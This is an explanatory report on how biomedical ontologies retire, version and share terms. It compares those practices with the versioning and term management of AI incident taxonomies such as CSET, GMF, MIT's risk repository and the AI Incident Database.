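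| Part of the entry | What editors do | Result for OBI:0001574 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Keep it | OBI:0001574 |
| Name | Put "obsolete" in front | obsolete cell lysate MHC competitive binding assay using radioactivity detection |
| Written definition | Keep it, optionally with a label | Original wording |
| Status | Add a flag that programs can read | Deprecated: true |
| Formal relations to other terms | Remove them | None |
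| Replacement | Add a pointer, if a suitable term exists | Replaced by OBI:0001544 |
| Reason | Optionally record it | Terms merged |

Anyone who finds OBI:0001574 in an old dataset can therefore look up what it meant and which term to use now. Editors must remove a retired term's formal relations because programs draw inferences from them, and a term left in the hierarchy would still affect the results. They must also repair the gap it leaves. If A is part of B and B is part of C, editors who retire B can record directly that A is part of C.

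The pointer to a replacement comes in two forms. "Replaced by" means that the new term is an exact substitute, so a program can transfer the old annotations. "Consider" lists terms that might be suitable, and a person has to choose between them. The Cell Ontology's *Keep terms up-to-date*, a guide for people who annotate data with its cell types, gives an example of each. "Osteoprogenitor cell" (CL:0000375) has a single safe replacement, CL:0007010. "Cell by function" (CL:0000144) has none, because editors decided that every cell can be classified by its function and the term therefore meant no more than "cell". Its entry lists "cell", "native cell" and "cell in vitro" as possibilities, and someone has to work out which fits each old annotation.

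A "replaced by" pointer also helps people with outdated copies of an ontology. *10 Simple Rules for Improving Your Standardized Fields and Terms* (2025) recommends that databases follow the pointer and substitute the current term when a user enters a retired one. But an exact replacement cannot correct an annotation that was wrong to begin with. The Gene Ontology's editors retired "apoptosis inhibitor activity" because they had filed it as a molecular function when it described a biological process. They replaced it with "negative regulation of apoptotic process", which means suppressing a form of cell death. According to *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (2014), curators carefully review existing annotations before such a replacement so that they don't carry mistakes across.

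Editors can also restore a retired term. Gene Ontology's *Restoring an Obsolete Ontology Term* tells them to announce the change, remove the obsolete markings and pointers, put the term back in the hierarchy and note that it has been reinstated. The term can keep its original identifier because that identifier was never deleted or given to another term.

### What the Gene Ontology has retired

The Gene Ontology has recently retired far more terms than it has added. Aleksander and colleagues compared its November 2022 and July 2025 releases, which are published versions that users can cite. The starting totals come from *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2023).

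| Branch | Terms, November 2022 | Added | Obsoleted | Terms, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | 11,271 | 359 | 1,483 | 10,155 |
| Cellular component | 4,039 | 103 | 90 | 4,052 |
| Biological process | 27,993 | 306 | 2,600 | 25,699 |
| Total | 43,303 | 768 | 4,173 | 39,906 |

The ontology lost almost a tenth of its terms in under three years. The final total is eight terms higher than the additions and retirements would produce. All eight are in the molecular function branch, and editors may have reinstated them.

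The Gene Ontology now retires terms much faster than it used to. *OnEX* (2009), a study of how life-science ontologies change, found that the Gene Ontology had more than doubled in five years, from 13,163 terms to 28,250, while losing about 25 a month. It has recently been losing about 128 a month.

The Gene Ontology retired terms at roughly twice the monthly rate in the recent period as in 2020 to 2022, but its two papers count them differently. The 2023 paper lists 866 terms as obsoleted in the earlier period and counts another 559 separately as "merged", a category that includes obsolete terms with a direct replacement. The later paper puts retired terms with and without replacements in one column, which totals 4,173 in a little under three years. That total is therefore best compared with 1,425 terms in two years, since comparing it with 866 alone would suggest almost a fivefold increase.

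Until 2022, Gene Ontology editors merged equivalent terms, listing the old identifier as an alternative in the entry for the term they kept. *Merging Ontology Terms* warned editors that if they merged X into Y, they might also have to merge related terms, such as "regulation of X" into "regulation of Y". Since 2022, editors have instead retired the redundant term and added a "replaced by" pointer, so the retired term keeps its own entry.

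Aleksander and colleagues say editors removed the terms mainly to simplify the ontology, reduce redundancy and limit the biological process branch to genuine processes. For example, "histone H2A acetylation" was listed as a process, but it is a single chemical reaction, which belongs under molecular function. Other retired terms described what happened when researchers disturbed a cell in an experiment, rather than what a gene normally does. Some combined several ideas, such as "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus". Curators can now express these combinations by linking simpler annotations in a model of the whole pathway. Editors also removed terms for the intermediate steps of reactions and for substances that enzymes do not act on in living organisms.

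The 2023 paper gives similar reasons for earlier retirements, along with a few cases in which the science was wrong. Researchers had identified a protein as interleukin-14, an immune signalling molecule, but a later correction showed that they had misread the gene. Editors retired all seven terms that mentioned interleukin-14. They also retire terms that rest only on retracted papers. Editors retired "rubidium ion transport" because rubidium, which researchers use to trace the movement of potassium, has no role of its own in the body.

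### Releases and advance notice

A researcher who used the Gene Ontology in 2022 needs to be able to find that version later, including the terms that editors have since retired. The OBO Foundry's Principle 4, *Versioning*, requires maintainers to give every official release its own permanent web address and never to alter its files. Bug fixes go into the next release. If maintainers changed an existing release, two researchers could cite the same version and get different results because one had downloaded it before the fix. If maintainers move the files, they must redirect the old address.

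The Gene Ontology publishes a citable release every month and archives old ones on its own site and on Zenodo, a public research repository. Aleksander and colleagues ask researchers to name the release they used, which helps readers of their own paper. Its text misprints the date of the earlier release as November 2025, but readers can still find the right file because the address beside it has the correct date, 3 November 2022.

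An archive protects past work, but users also need time to prepare for changes. The OBO Foundry's Principle 13, *Notification of Changes*, recommends that maintainers announce plans to retire terms or make major changes to the hierarchy at least seven days before the release, for example on a mailing list. A release note published with the release doesn't count, because by then it is too late for users to object or update their data.

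Seven days is a short time to check thousands of annotations. Mondo, an ontology of diseases, allows two months before editors retire or merge a term, according to Mondo's *merging and obsoleting*. Users who exchange data may also need to switch versions together. Drug companies and regulators report side effects using MedDRA, a shared vocabulary with a new version every six months. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated 2026) tells them to coordinate when they adopt each version.

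### Dates or version numbers

The Foundry prefers to identify releases by date but also accepts numbers. ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals, counts its releases and had one numbered 187. Semantic versioning, a convention from software, uses three numbers to show how much has changed. *Best Practices for Implementing FAIR Vocabularies and Ontologies on the Web* (Garijo and Poveda-Villalón, 2020) recommends it for ontologies. Under this scheme, version 1.0.0 could become 2.0.0 with a new set of terms for new uses, 1.1.0 with a single added term, or 1.0.1 with a corrected label.

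A date works better than a version number for a large vocabulary that changes constantly, such as the Gene Ontology. Its users mainly need to know which release a study used and how old that release is. If removing terms counted as a major change, nearly every monthly release would be a major version, and the version number would be little more than a count of months. A major version is also a less useful warning when editors are not allowed to change the meaning of existing terms.

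Semantic versioning is more useful when software depends on a small, stable structure. If a program expects a record to have a severity field, removing that field could break it, and a programmer can see the risk from a new major version number before upgrading. TED's *eProcurement Ontology Versioning Rules*, for the EU's ontology of public purchasing, link version numbers to compatibility with existing applications and queries for this reason. In *Ontologies versioning*, a mailing-list discussion, Mungall (2017), who works on the Gene Ontology, noted that most OBO ontologies use dates, but thought semantic versioning could work well for data schemas and for "upper" ontologies, which contain only very general terms. Another participant, Sivaram Arabandi, found the rules of semantic versioning messy and preferred a plain counter, with a new term whenever a meaning changed.

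MedDRA's version numbers show which parts of the hierarchy have changed. Version 25.1 was a "simple change version", with changes only at the two lowest levels, according to MedDRA MSSO's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022). Users could therefore tell that the broader categories were the same as before, even though the maintainers had approved 871 change requests.

Neither system shows which terms have changed. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* criticises the common practice of putting a new date on the whole ontology without identifying the changed terms, and proposes tracking versions at a finer level. Users of an archived ontology can at least compare two releases to find the changes themselves.

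### What the Foundry can check

The OBO Foundry checks its ontologies automatically and publishes the results on its OBO Dashboard web page. For principle 4, the software checks that a release has a properly formatted address with a date or version number. For principle 19, it reports an error if a retired term lacks either the word "obsolete" in its name or the machine-readable flag, or if it still has formal relations to other terms.

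None of these tests can detect a change in a term's meaning. An editor could rewrite a definition to cover different things under the same identifier, and the ontology would still pass. There is also no automatic check that editors give advance notice of changes. For the rules that matter most to people with old data, ontologies therefore rely on editors to comply and on users to notice when they don't.

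Ontologies comply unevenly with the rules that software can check. *OBO Foundry in 2021* (Jackson and colleagues, 2021) reported that all 175 active ontologies passed four checks in May 2021, including those for file format and identifiers. Only 19 passed the check for written definitions, which an ontology failed if a single definition was missing or duplicated. Versioning was not among the four checks that all the ontologies passed. *Features of a FAIR vocabulary* (Xu, Juty and colleagues, 2023) examined 199 ontologies in a public catalogue not limited to the Foundry. About 59 per cent had version addresses with a date and 2.5 per cent used numbers, but nearly 32 per cent had no valid version address that a program could read.

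Publishing the results seems to help. Jackson and colleagues compared 223 ontologies before and after the Foundry announced the dashboard to their maintainers in early 2020, and found significantly fewer errors afterwards. They had no comparison group, but the checks stayed the same throughout, and several maintainers had started fixing problems the dashboard listed. In 2024 the Foundry added another incentive by changing its homepage to highlight the ontologies that meet its principles, according to the fifth OBO Foundry newsletter.

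An ontology passes the OBO Foundry's dashboard overall if it has no errors, even if it has warnings. The Gene Ontology passed in the *Dashboard Report* for November 2025 with one warning, for using seven relations from outside the Foundry's standard set. OBI passed in the September 2026 report with two warnings, one for using 30 such relations and one for three missing definitions.

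## Do the AI taxonomies keep track of their own changes?

The AI taxonomies only partly keep track of their own changes. CSET separates the labels from the two editions of its harm taxonomy, and MIT numbers and dates each version of its risk repository. GMF, the taxonomy of causes, has no public version history. None of the three has permanent identifiers like those of the Gene Ontology, or pointers from old terms to their replacements.

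The table compares the three taxonomies the AIID currently lists. "Not found" means there is no public evidence of the practice, though the stewards may keep unpublished records.

| Question | CSET | GMF | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each term have a permanent identifier? | Not found | Not found | No; numbers such as 7.3 show a term's position |
| Are releases numbered or dated? | Two numbered editions; the guide to the second has a date | Not found | Four numbered and dated versions |
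| Can users retrieve old releases? | Yes, the first edition's definitions are still online | Not found, apart from the original paper | Not found for the database |
| Is there a change log? | Not found | Not found | Partial, in blog posts |
| Do retired terms stay on record with pointers? | They stay on record, without pointers | Not found | Not found |
| Do annotations record the release they used? | The edition only | Not found | Not found |

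The AIID gives every incident a number but identifies terms only by their wording. AVID, the database of weaknesses in AI systems, gives its terms codes, such as E0101 for "Group fairness" and L06 for "Deployment", as *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* shows. Its maintainers could therefore rename either term without losing track of old records. But the code E0101 also places "Group fairness" under E0100, "Bias/Discrimination", so it would become misleading if they moved the term to another group.

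### CSET's two editions

According to McGregor, CSET's first edition covered every incident in the AIID when it went online in July 2021. Labels from that edition still exist for 100 incidents. CSET reports on its project page (2023, later updated) that it developed the second edition and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped annotating. Paeth and colleagues found only 214 incidents with CSET labels in the AIID. Annotators may have labeled the rest after that count, or CSET may not have published all the labels.

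CSET kept its old labels under the name CSETv0 rather than converting them to the new edition. The newer labels are under CSETv1, so researchers who download the data can tell the two sets apart. On this point CSET follows the biomedical rule better than MIT or GMF.

The AIID's web pages are less reliable than the data. CSETv0, the first edition of the CSET taxonomy, is missing from the current list of taxonomies but is not marked as retired on its own page. The English version of that page calls CSETv0 the "second edition" and describes a procedure with two independent annotators, in the same words as the page for CSETv1. A reader could conclude that two CSET annotators had checked labels that Georgetown students applied. The French version has a description of GMF and the names of GMF's maintainers above CSET's definitions.

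Neither edition's page links old fields to new ones, so anyone who wants a single series has to compare the definitions. The results of that comparison vary a good deal across five fields.

| Subject | First edition | Second edition | What happens to the old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | True or false | Number of deaths | "False" becomes 0; someone must look up the number for 8 incidents |
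| Autonomy | High, medium or low | Autonomy1, 2 or 3 | "Low" becomes Autonomy3 and "high" probably Autonomy1; someone must reread the 36 "medium" incidents |
| Public sector | Use by the public sector, or to administer public goods such as transport | Use in the part of the economy that government controls and operates | "No" usually stays "no"; someone must reread the 12 "yes" incidents |
| Intent | Whether the system acted as its owners expected | Whether someone built or deployed the system to do harm | Someone must reread them all |
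| Technical cause | Specification, robustness or assurance | No such field | No replacement |

A researcher can still compare fatal incidents across the two editions, because any number above zero in the second means the same as "true" in the first. Intent is harder to compare. If an autonomous weapon malfunctioned and hit the wrong target, a researcher using the first edition would classify it as an accident, but one using the second would record that someone had designed the system to do harm.

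The second edition may also have changed while annotators were using it. The file name of its annotation guide includes the date 25 July 2023, more than a year after the work began. CSET keeps the guide on GitHub but has published no formal releases of it there, and the AI Incident Database's list of CSETv1 fields does not include one for the version of the guide an annotator followed. If CSET revised its instructions in the first year, readers cannot tell from the labels which of them were made before the revision.

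The guide does number its questions, and a few of those numbers appear in the definitions on the AIID's page. For example, the field for notes on the level of tangible harm includes an instruction to give an explanation "if for 3.5 you select unclear", but the page does not show which question is 3.5.

### Four versions of the MIT repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has the best public record of its releases. Its *Repository Update* (2025) lists four releases and the number of frameworks (published classifications of AI risk) that each one added.

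| Version | Date | Frameworks | Risks in the database | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | More than 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | More than 1,700 | 24 |

This history covers the database of risks better than the taxonomy. Its entry for version 3 mentions nine new frameworks and about 600 new risks, but not the new subdomain, 7.6 "Multi-agent risks". Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary of the changes, includes that addition. MIT also published a post about the April 2025 update, so the information is public, but a user has to gather it from several places.

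Version 4 of MIT's repository added about 200 risks to the previous 1,612, which should make roughly 1,800, but the total for its 74 frameworks is 1,725. MIT may have merged or removed some entries, or counted the additions differently, and a full change log would explain the difference.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe how they revised their taxonomy as they found more frameworks. When a risk did not fit, they revised an existing category, created a new one or changed the structure. This is a reasonable way to build a taxonomy, but once people have used the taxonomy to label incidents, each revision can change what the older labels mean.

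For example, subdomain 7.6 covers risks from interactions between AI systems, including "new security vulnerabilities", while subdomain 2.2 already covered security vulnerabilities in general. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) explains that a single coder assigns each risk to the most suitable category. A security flaw that arises when several AI systems interact would probably have gone into 2.2 in version 2, but could go into 7.6 in version 3. The share of risks in 2.2 could then fall without any improvement in security.

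About 3 per cent of the 1,612 risks are in category 7.6 (multi-agent risks), and they come from only about three documents, or 5 per cent of the total. Perhaps few authors had written about these risks, or perhaps MIT's coders did not go back over the older frameworks to look for them.

Slattery and colleagues now describe 24 subdomains and documents added up to March 2025 in their paper, but still recommend citing it as a 2024 work. A citation could therefore refer to the list of 23 subdomains or the list of 24. Sidhu and colleagues date the same work to 2026.

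The AI Incident Database's copy of MIT's taxonomy still had 23 subdomains in July 2026, more than a year after MIT added a twenty-fourth. A researcher who searched the 988 incidents on the database's MIT page for multi-agent failures would find none, because the copy has no term for them.

Further changes are likely. In December 2024, MIT planned to publish changes to its definitions every quarter in 2025, with a "stretch goal" of a larger revision that could add or remove categories. It released two versions in 2025. If it removes subdomain 4.2 and renumbers 4.3 as 4.2, the code "4.2" will mean cyberattacks and weapons in old data but fraud and scams in new data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls its resources "living datasets", advises AI assistants to check its pages before quoting exact figures or version numbers, and directs users to the current spreadsheets. This advice doesn't help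 people who need to know what a label meant in 2024.

The annotator can change even when the taxonomy stays the same. Mylius designed the classification tool to use "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", a language model from Anthropic, so two incidents classified a year apart may have had different annotators. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A change of model could explain part of that rise if the newest model classified each year's incidents, but not if one model classified them all. Recording the model's version with each label would let readers check which happened.

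### GMF and AIAAIC

GMF has changed in ways that are hard to trace. Annotators can add terms to its lists, but the AI Incident Database's GMF page has no version number, date or record of additions. One of the most common causes on the page is "Limited Dataset", while the Facebook arrest has the label "Limited Training Data". These could be two terms with different meanings, different annotators' terms for the same thing, or an old and a new name for one term. If each term had an identifier, a reader could at least rule out the last possibility.

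GMF preserves more of the evidence behind its labels than the other two. Annotators can attach the passage from a news report that supports a label, along with their reasoning. If the steward later narrowed "Distributional Bias", a reviewer could often start from those passages instead of rereading every article.

The AIAAIC Repository replaced its harm taxonomy instead of revising it. The repository then held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and Abercrombie and colleagues explain that the old taxonomy had made it difficult to manage. Generative AI and emotion recognition had also created harms that the old terms did not cover well. A working group began in June 2023, met at least every two weeks and surveyed about 50 of the repository's users.

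Abercrombie and colleagues adjusted their definitions "week after week" as test annotators disagreed, so a label from the first round of tests may not mean the same as one from the last. This did no damage, because the tests were meant to find bad definitions before anyone relied on them. Biomedical editors have the same freedom before they publish a term. Abercrombie and colleagues also want the published taxonomy to be easy to update as technology develops. After publication, the repository would need numbered versions to keep old and new labels comparable.

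### Changes to the definition of an incident

The OECD kept its 2024 definition of an AI incident in its 2025 reporting framework, so organisations that had adopted the wording did not have to change it. But a fixed definition does not guarantee comparable counts. If the OECD changed the language models that select news stories for its monitor, the new models could select different stories.

The AIID added two terms to its vocabulary in December 2022. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain that reports had piled up in the editors' queue because they described risks that had not yet caused harm. One report described how researchers had fooled image-recognition software by making small changes to street signs. The editors created the term "issue" for such reports, defined as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".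 They did not change the definition of an incident, so the older counts were not affected.

The second new term, "variant", could affect incident counts. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Editors introduced the term because they expected generative AI to produce more incidents than they could record separately. If editors file the hundredth harmful answer from one chatbot as a variant, the number of separate incidents in the database will grow more slowly than before, even if harmful answers are becoming more common.

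Paeth and colleagues plan to align the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", which they expect to become the standard term. Changing only the name would create a new inconsistency, because a near miss is an incident in the AIID but a hazard for the OECD. Adopting the OECD's meaning would remove near misses from the AIID's incident count, so a chart covering the periods before and after the change would show a fall. Biomedical ontology editors would have to treat the narrower meaning of "incident" as a new term.

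### What the AIID's snapshots preserve

Anyone can download the whole AIID, and in 2021 McGregor offered a new snapshot every week. The AI Incident Database's developers' guide, *Artificial Intelligence Incident Database (AIID)*, explains how to rebuild a working copy from a snapshot. The database stores each taxonomy's field names, descriptions and permitted answers as well as the labels. A snapshot should therefore preserve the definitions in use on the day it was made, and a researcher can compare two snapshots to find changes.

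It is harder to tell which definition an annotator used. The guide's example of a stored label has fields for the incident number, taxonomy name, answers, notes and whether to publish it, but none for the taxonomy's version or the annotation date. If a steward rewrote a definition under the same name, the next snapshot would show the new definition beside labels applied under the old one.

CSET avoided this problem by giving its second edition a new name. The MIT labels are more vulnerable to it. If the AIID adds subdomain 7.6 (multi-agent risks) to its copy and keeps the name "MIT", the 988 existing classifications will look as though the annotator considered that subdomain and rejected it.

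Snapshots also leave out the reasons for a change and anything a steward keeps elsewhere, such as MIT's spreadsheets. The AIID's software does log the scripts that developers run to alter the database, so a programmer could reconstruct some of its history. But that log is for the website's maintainers, and a researcher counting incidents is unlikely to consult it.

### The "other" category

Version records show when a taxonomy changed, but its steward still has to decide how often to change it. Sidhu and colleagues raise this dilemma for lists of technologies. The "other" category fills up if an old list is left alone, but constant revision breaks comparisons between years.

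Suppose a steward wrote a list in 2016 with terms for convolutional neural networks (then the standard design for recognising images), decision trees, regression and "other". According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's timeline, systems for generating video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Most of those incidents, and most incidents involving chatbots, would go under "other".

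The steward could add "transformer" and "diffusion model", the design behind many image generators. The count for "other" would then fall sharply, but the counts for convolutional networks and decision trees would stay comparable if their definitions stayed the same. Only the incidents under "other" would need rereading. The dilemma is therefore less severe if stewards follow the biomedical rule and add terms without redefining the existing ones. It remains serious when they redraw the whole list, or when annotators have avoided "other" by choosing the nearest available term.

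Rereading may not settle the matter, because annotators often have to guess a system's design. The GMF page lists "Transformer" as a "potential" technology in 33 incidents, but not among the five most common "known" technologies.

CSET tried to avoid "other" by letting annotators write their own tags. In the first edition, the most common tags for tools and techniques were "machine learning", "facial recognition", "open-source", "natural language processing" and "environmental sensing". These tags describe different kinds of things. Machine learning is a field of research, facial recognition is an application, and "open-source" describes how developers share software. Suggested entries in the second edition include "neural networks", "classifier" and "NLP/text analytics", and an annotator could reasonably tag a chatbot with either "neural networks" or "NLP/text analytics". Free text can describe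 any new technology, but the counts then depend on which words annotators choose.

Very broad terms last longer. The first CSET edition also recorded whether a system was meant to perceive its surroundings ("perception"), make decisions ("cognition") or carry them out ("action"). These functions apply to a transformer as well as to any earlier design. But annotators chose "perception" for 66 of the 100 incidents, "cognition" for 80 and "action" for 57, an average of about two functions per incident, so the terms do little to distinguish kinds of incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as a separate open problem, asking whether categories can cover everything without becoming too coarse to be informative.

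A steward could use a hierarchy to add terms for new technologies while keeping counts for broad terms comparable over time. For example, convolutional networks and transformers are both neural networks, so "neural network" could remain a permanent broad term, with new designs added beneath it. GMF records technologies in more detail than the other taxonomies here, but its lists are flat rather than hierarchical.

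### Splitting an AI term by the biomedical procedure

MIT's subdomain 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", covers financial scams, cheating, blackmail and sexual deepfakes. Suppose MIT adopted the biomedical procedure to count these harms more precisely. The identifiers, dates and incidents in this example are invented.

MIT announces the change in January 2027, so users have two months to object or prepare. The 1 March release adds three new terms and keeps the old one on record.

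| Identifier | Name | Definition | Status and pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIH:0000118 | obsolete fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Original wording | Deprecated; consider AIH:0000201, AIH:0000202 or AIH:0000203 |
| AIH:0000201 | Deception or coercion for gain | Using AI to obtain money or another advantage by deceiving or threatening someone | Active |
| AIH:0000202 | Humiliating or sexual imagery | Using AI to make humiliating or sexual images of a real person | Active |
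| AIH:0000203 | Targeted manipulation | Using AI to manipulate the beliefs or behaviour of a chosen person | Active |

Editors also remove the old term from under "Malicious actors & misuse". None of the new terms is an exact substitute, so the pointers to them are marked "consider", and a person has to look at each incident.

| Incident | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| A caller uses a cloned voice to persuade an accountant to transfer money | AIH:0000118 | AIH:0000201 |
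| Pupils circulate a fake nude image of a classmate | AIH:0000118 | AIH:0000202 |
| A blackmailer makes a fake nude image of a man and demands money from him | AIH:0000118 | AIH:0000201 and AIH:0000202 |

Each new label records the March 2027 release, and the old label stays in the incident's history with the release its annotator used. If nobody has time to review the third incident, it keeps AIH:0000118, whose definition is still on record.

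The three incidents now have four labels, so adding up the counts for the new terms would make it look as if incidents had increased. To continue the old series, a researcher should count each incident once if it has any of the three new terms. As in the privacy example, this works only if the new terms together cover the same cases as the old one. If the editors had defined "Targeted manipulation" as manipulating a chosen person *or group*, it could have included political campaigns from subdomain 4.1, "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale".

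MIT could also keep the old term, with its meaning unchanged, and place the three new ones beneath it. Every incident under a narrower term would then also count under the broad one, so a program could continue the old series without anyone rereading the records. This would take less work and be better for anyone who still needs the combined figure. Retiring the term makes more sense if the combined figure does more harm than good, for example because readers keep mistaking it for the number of financial scams.

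## Has the rule that each term has one home worked in biomedicine?

Splitting a term works only if everyone who uses it accepts one steward's decision. Biomedical ontologies try to ensure this by giving each term a single home, and they have partly succeeded. Developers reuse many of each other's terms, but they still define thousands of terms more than once, and some ontologies have too few maintainers or none.

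### One home and one contact person

Under the OBO Foundry's orthogonality rule, developers define each term in only one ontology, and anyone else who needs the term imports it. A separate rule requires each ontology to have one named contact person. "One curator per term" would be a misleading summary because it combines these two rules, neither of which limits who may use a term. Curators at the fly, yeast and mouse databases can all annotate genes with "DNA-binding transcription factor activity", but only the Gene Ontology defines it.

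Orthogonality depends on the OBO Foundry's *Scope (principle 5)*, which requires each ontology to state its subject, ideally a narrow one, and keep to it. Developers who need a term from outside that subject should import it from the appropriate ontology. They may write their own only if no such ontology exists and they need the term immediately. They should keep these terms in a separate file that others can reuse and perhaps develop into a new ontology. The Foundry still describes the wording of this principle as in progress.

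The OBO Foundry's rule about contacts is called *Locus of Authority* (principle 11). The contact person answers to users and to the Foundry, and mediates discussions about how the ontology should keep up with the science. This person can delegate the writing of definitions.

A mailing list does not satisfy principle 11. Everyone on a list can assume that somebody else will reply, so a question may go unanswered. The Foundry may also need to discuss funding or a possible collaboration in private. The Foundry also rejects help desks, group addresses, issue trackers and the email address of the contact's assistant. An ontology can have backup contacts, but each must be an individual. A contact should find a replacement before leaving.

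### The case for orthogonality

In *The OBO Foundry* (2007), Smith, Ashburner and colleagues set out a plan to reform the existing ontologies together and build new ones on shared principles, so that the growing number of ontologies would not make data harder to combine.

Smith, in *Ontology (Science)* (2008), gives a longer defence of orthogonality. His main concern was data silos. Researchers were under pressure to share their data in a form that others could use, but they often didn't know which vocabulary to adopt, so many invented their own. With orthogonality, newcomers would know where to look. Researchers could also add up annotations made by different groups. Readers of AI incident data cannot do this when there are two definitions of a robustness failure. And nobody would need mappings between rival terms, which Smith considered expensive, error-prone and hard to keep up to date.

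The rule also divides the work among experts, who maintain the terms in their own fields. When they correct a term, the correction passes to every ontology that has borrowed it. Developers can also build complicated terms from simpler ones in several sources. Smith's example is the effect of viral infection on cell function in shrimp, which combines terms for virus, infection, cell, function and shrimp.

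Some critics took the rule to mean that there is only one correct way to describe each subject. Smith denied this. He saw benefits in other groups developing rival ontologies, and expected the Foundry to adopt an outside ontology if it was better than its own.

Mark Musen, a biomedical informatics researcher at Stanford, raised a more difficult objection, which Smith quotes. Musen doubted that every subject has one perspective that should become the standard. Scientists who publish an experiment need different distinctions from those who carry it out, and a sponsor estimating its cost or a committee judging its ethics would need others.

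Smith replied that about two dozen research communities had already adopted a single ontology of experiments, OBI, though he conceded that it served none of Musen's purposes perfectly. *Modeling biomedical experimental processes with OBI* (2010) explains that separate groups studying gene activity, proteins and metabolism had built overlapping ontologies, even though they all needed terms such as "investigation" and "assay". OBI shows that groups with different needs can agree on a shared core, but it doesn't show that the core will suit each group as well as its own ontology would.

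For special purposes, Smith recommended "application ontologies", which developers assemble from the terms in shared "reference ontologies". A hospital running a clinical trial could have its own vocabulary without redefining "cell" or "infection". If a term was missing, the hospital would ask the maintainers of the relevant reference ontology to add it. The plan therefore depends on how quickly those maintainers respond.

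### How importing works

An imported term keeps its original identifier, so data labelled with it in either ontology will match. For example, the Human Phenotype Ontology, which describes the signs and symptoms of disease, has a term for an impaired ability of the kidneys to concentrate urine (HPO:0004727). *The Sickle Cell Disease Ontology* (2022) describes how the developers of an ontology for that disease reused the term, adding a synonym and a note that the problem appears in the first decade of life. An imported term can have a local identifier during editing, but their software replaces it with the original when it builds a release, so the additions don't create a second term.

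Developers have to find the right term first. *10 Simple Rules for Improving Your Standardized Fields and Terms* advises them to look past the first search result, read the definition as well as the name, and check the terms above and below it in the hierarchy. It is a good sign if several ontologies already reuse a term, because other developers have examined it.

Some ontologies are small or general enough to import whole. *VO* (2025) reports that the Vaccine Ontology's developers imported all of the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a set of very general terms, but picked terms individually from most other sources. An ontology can consist almost entirely of borrowed terms. *Design of the formalized and integrated Alzheimer's Disease Ontology* (2023) reports that 1,910 of the ontology's 1,963 terms came from other OBO ontologies.

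A borrowed term can go out of date if its home ontology changes and the borrower doesn't update the copy. The risk is greater with second-hand copies. The Cell Ontology, for example, uses terms from the Gene Ontology to describe what cells do, so anyone who extracts part of the Cell Ontology may also get its copies of Gene Ontology terms. *Development of an Application Ontology for Beta Cell Genomics* describes how developers deleted the definitions from such copies because they might no longer match the originals.

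Borrowing can also cause errors when two ontologies follow different conventions. ChEBI, the ontology of chemicals, records roles that a chemical *may* have, such as "drug" or "hormone". In the Gene Ontology, a narrower term must *always* be a kind of the broader one. When software combined the two, it inferred that "ATP binding" was a kind of "drug binding", although ATP, which cells use for energy, is not always a drug. The Gene Ontology's editors decided to stop using ChEBI roles for these inferences, according to *The Gene Ontology resource* (2020). Each ontology was consistent by its own rules, so giving every term one home would not have prevented the error.

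### How much reuse and how much overlap

In *How orthogonal are the OBO Foundry ontologies?*, Ghazvinian, Noy and Musen (2011) tested whether the Foundry was approaching its goal. They compared 53 ontologies, all candidates for membership, at three dates six months apart. Their software put the terms' main names into lower case, removed spaces and punctuation, and looked for exact matches between ontologies.

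A match counted as reuse if the two terms had the same identifier, if the developer had evidently tried to use the same one, or if one entry cross-referenced the other. All other matches counted as overlap, meaning that two ontologies had terms with the same name but no link between them.

| | September 2009 | March 2010 | September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in the 53 ontologies | 272,168 | 311,351 | 318,872 |
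| Reuse, as a share of terms | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Overlap, as a share of terms | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The number of cases of reuse rose by more than half, from 10,972 to 17,067. But 37 of the 53 ontologies still reused no terms, and four accounted for about 80 per cent of the reuse. The number of overlapping pairs also rose, from 9,598 to 9,992, and overlap fell slightly as a share of terms only because the ontologies had grown.

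In the last snapshot, 51 of the 53 ontologies (96 per cent) had some overlap. A single shared name was enough to count, so this figure makes the problem look worse than it is. Seven ontologies had five or fewer overlapping terms, and in about a third, less than 4 per cent of terms overlapped.

Matching by name misses duplicates with different names, such as "cardiac muscle" and "myocardium". In an earlier test on anatomy ontologies, a looser version of the method found 65 per cent of the true matches, so Ghazvinian and colleagues expected their stricter version to find fewer and treated their count of overlap as a minimum.

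The method also counts some terms that are not duplicates. It matches "Lung" in an ontology of mouse anatomy with "Lung" in one of human anatomy, although the two terms refer to organs of different species. This matters because anatomy had the most overlap. Among the first six ontologies that the Foundry accepted as full members, 109 of the 135 overlaps were between the frog and zebrafish anatomy ontologies. The true amount of duplication could be higher or lower than 3 per cent, depending on whether the missed synonyms outnumber these false matches.

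Ghazvinian and colleagues concluded that full orthogonality would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to achieve. The overlap was spread thinly across many ontologies, so many teams would have to cooperate to remove it. In anatomy, the right solution was also unclear. Developers could rename "lung" to "mouse lung" in one ontology and "human lung" in another, or keep the shared name and record how the organs correspond.

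New overlap also appeared between March and September 2010, when three ontologies added their own versions of terms from BFO, which was designed for other ontologies to reuse.

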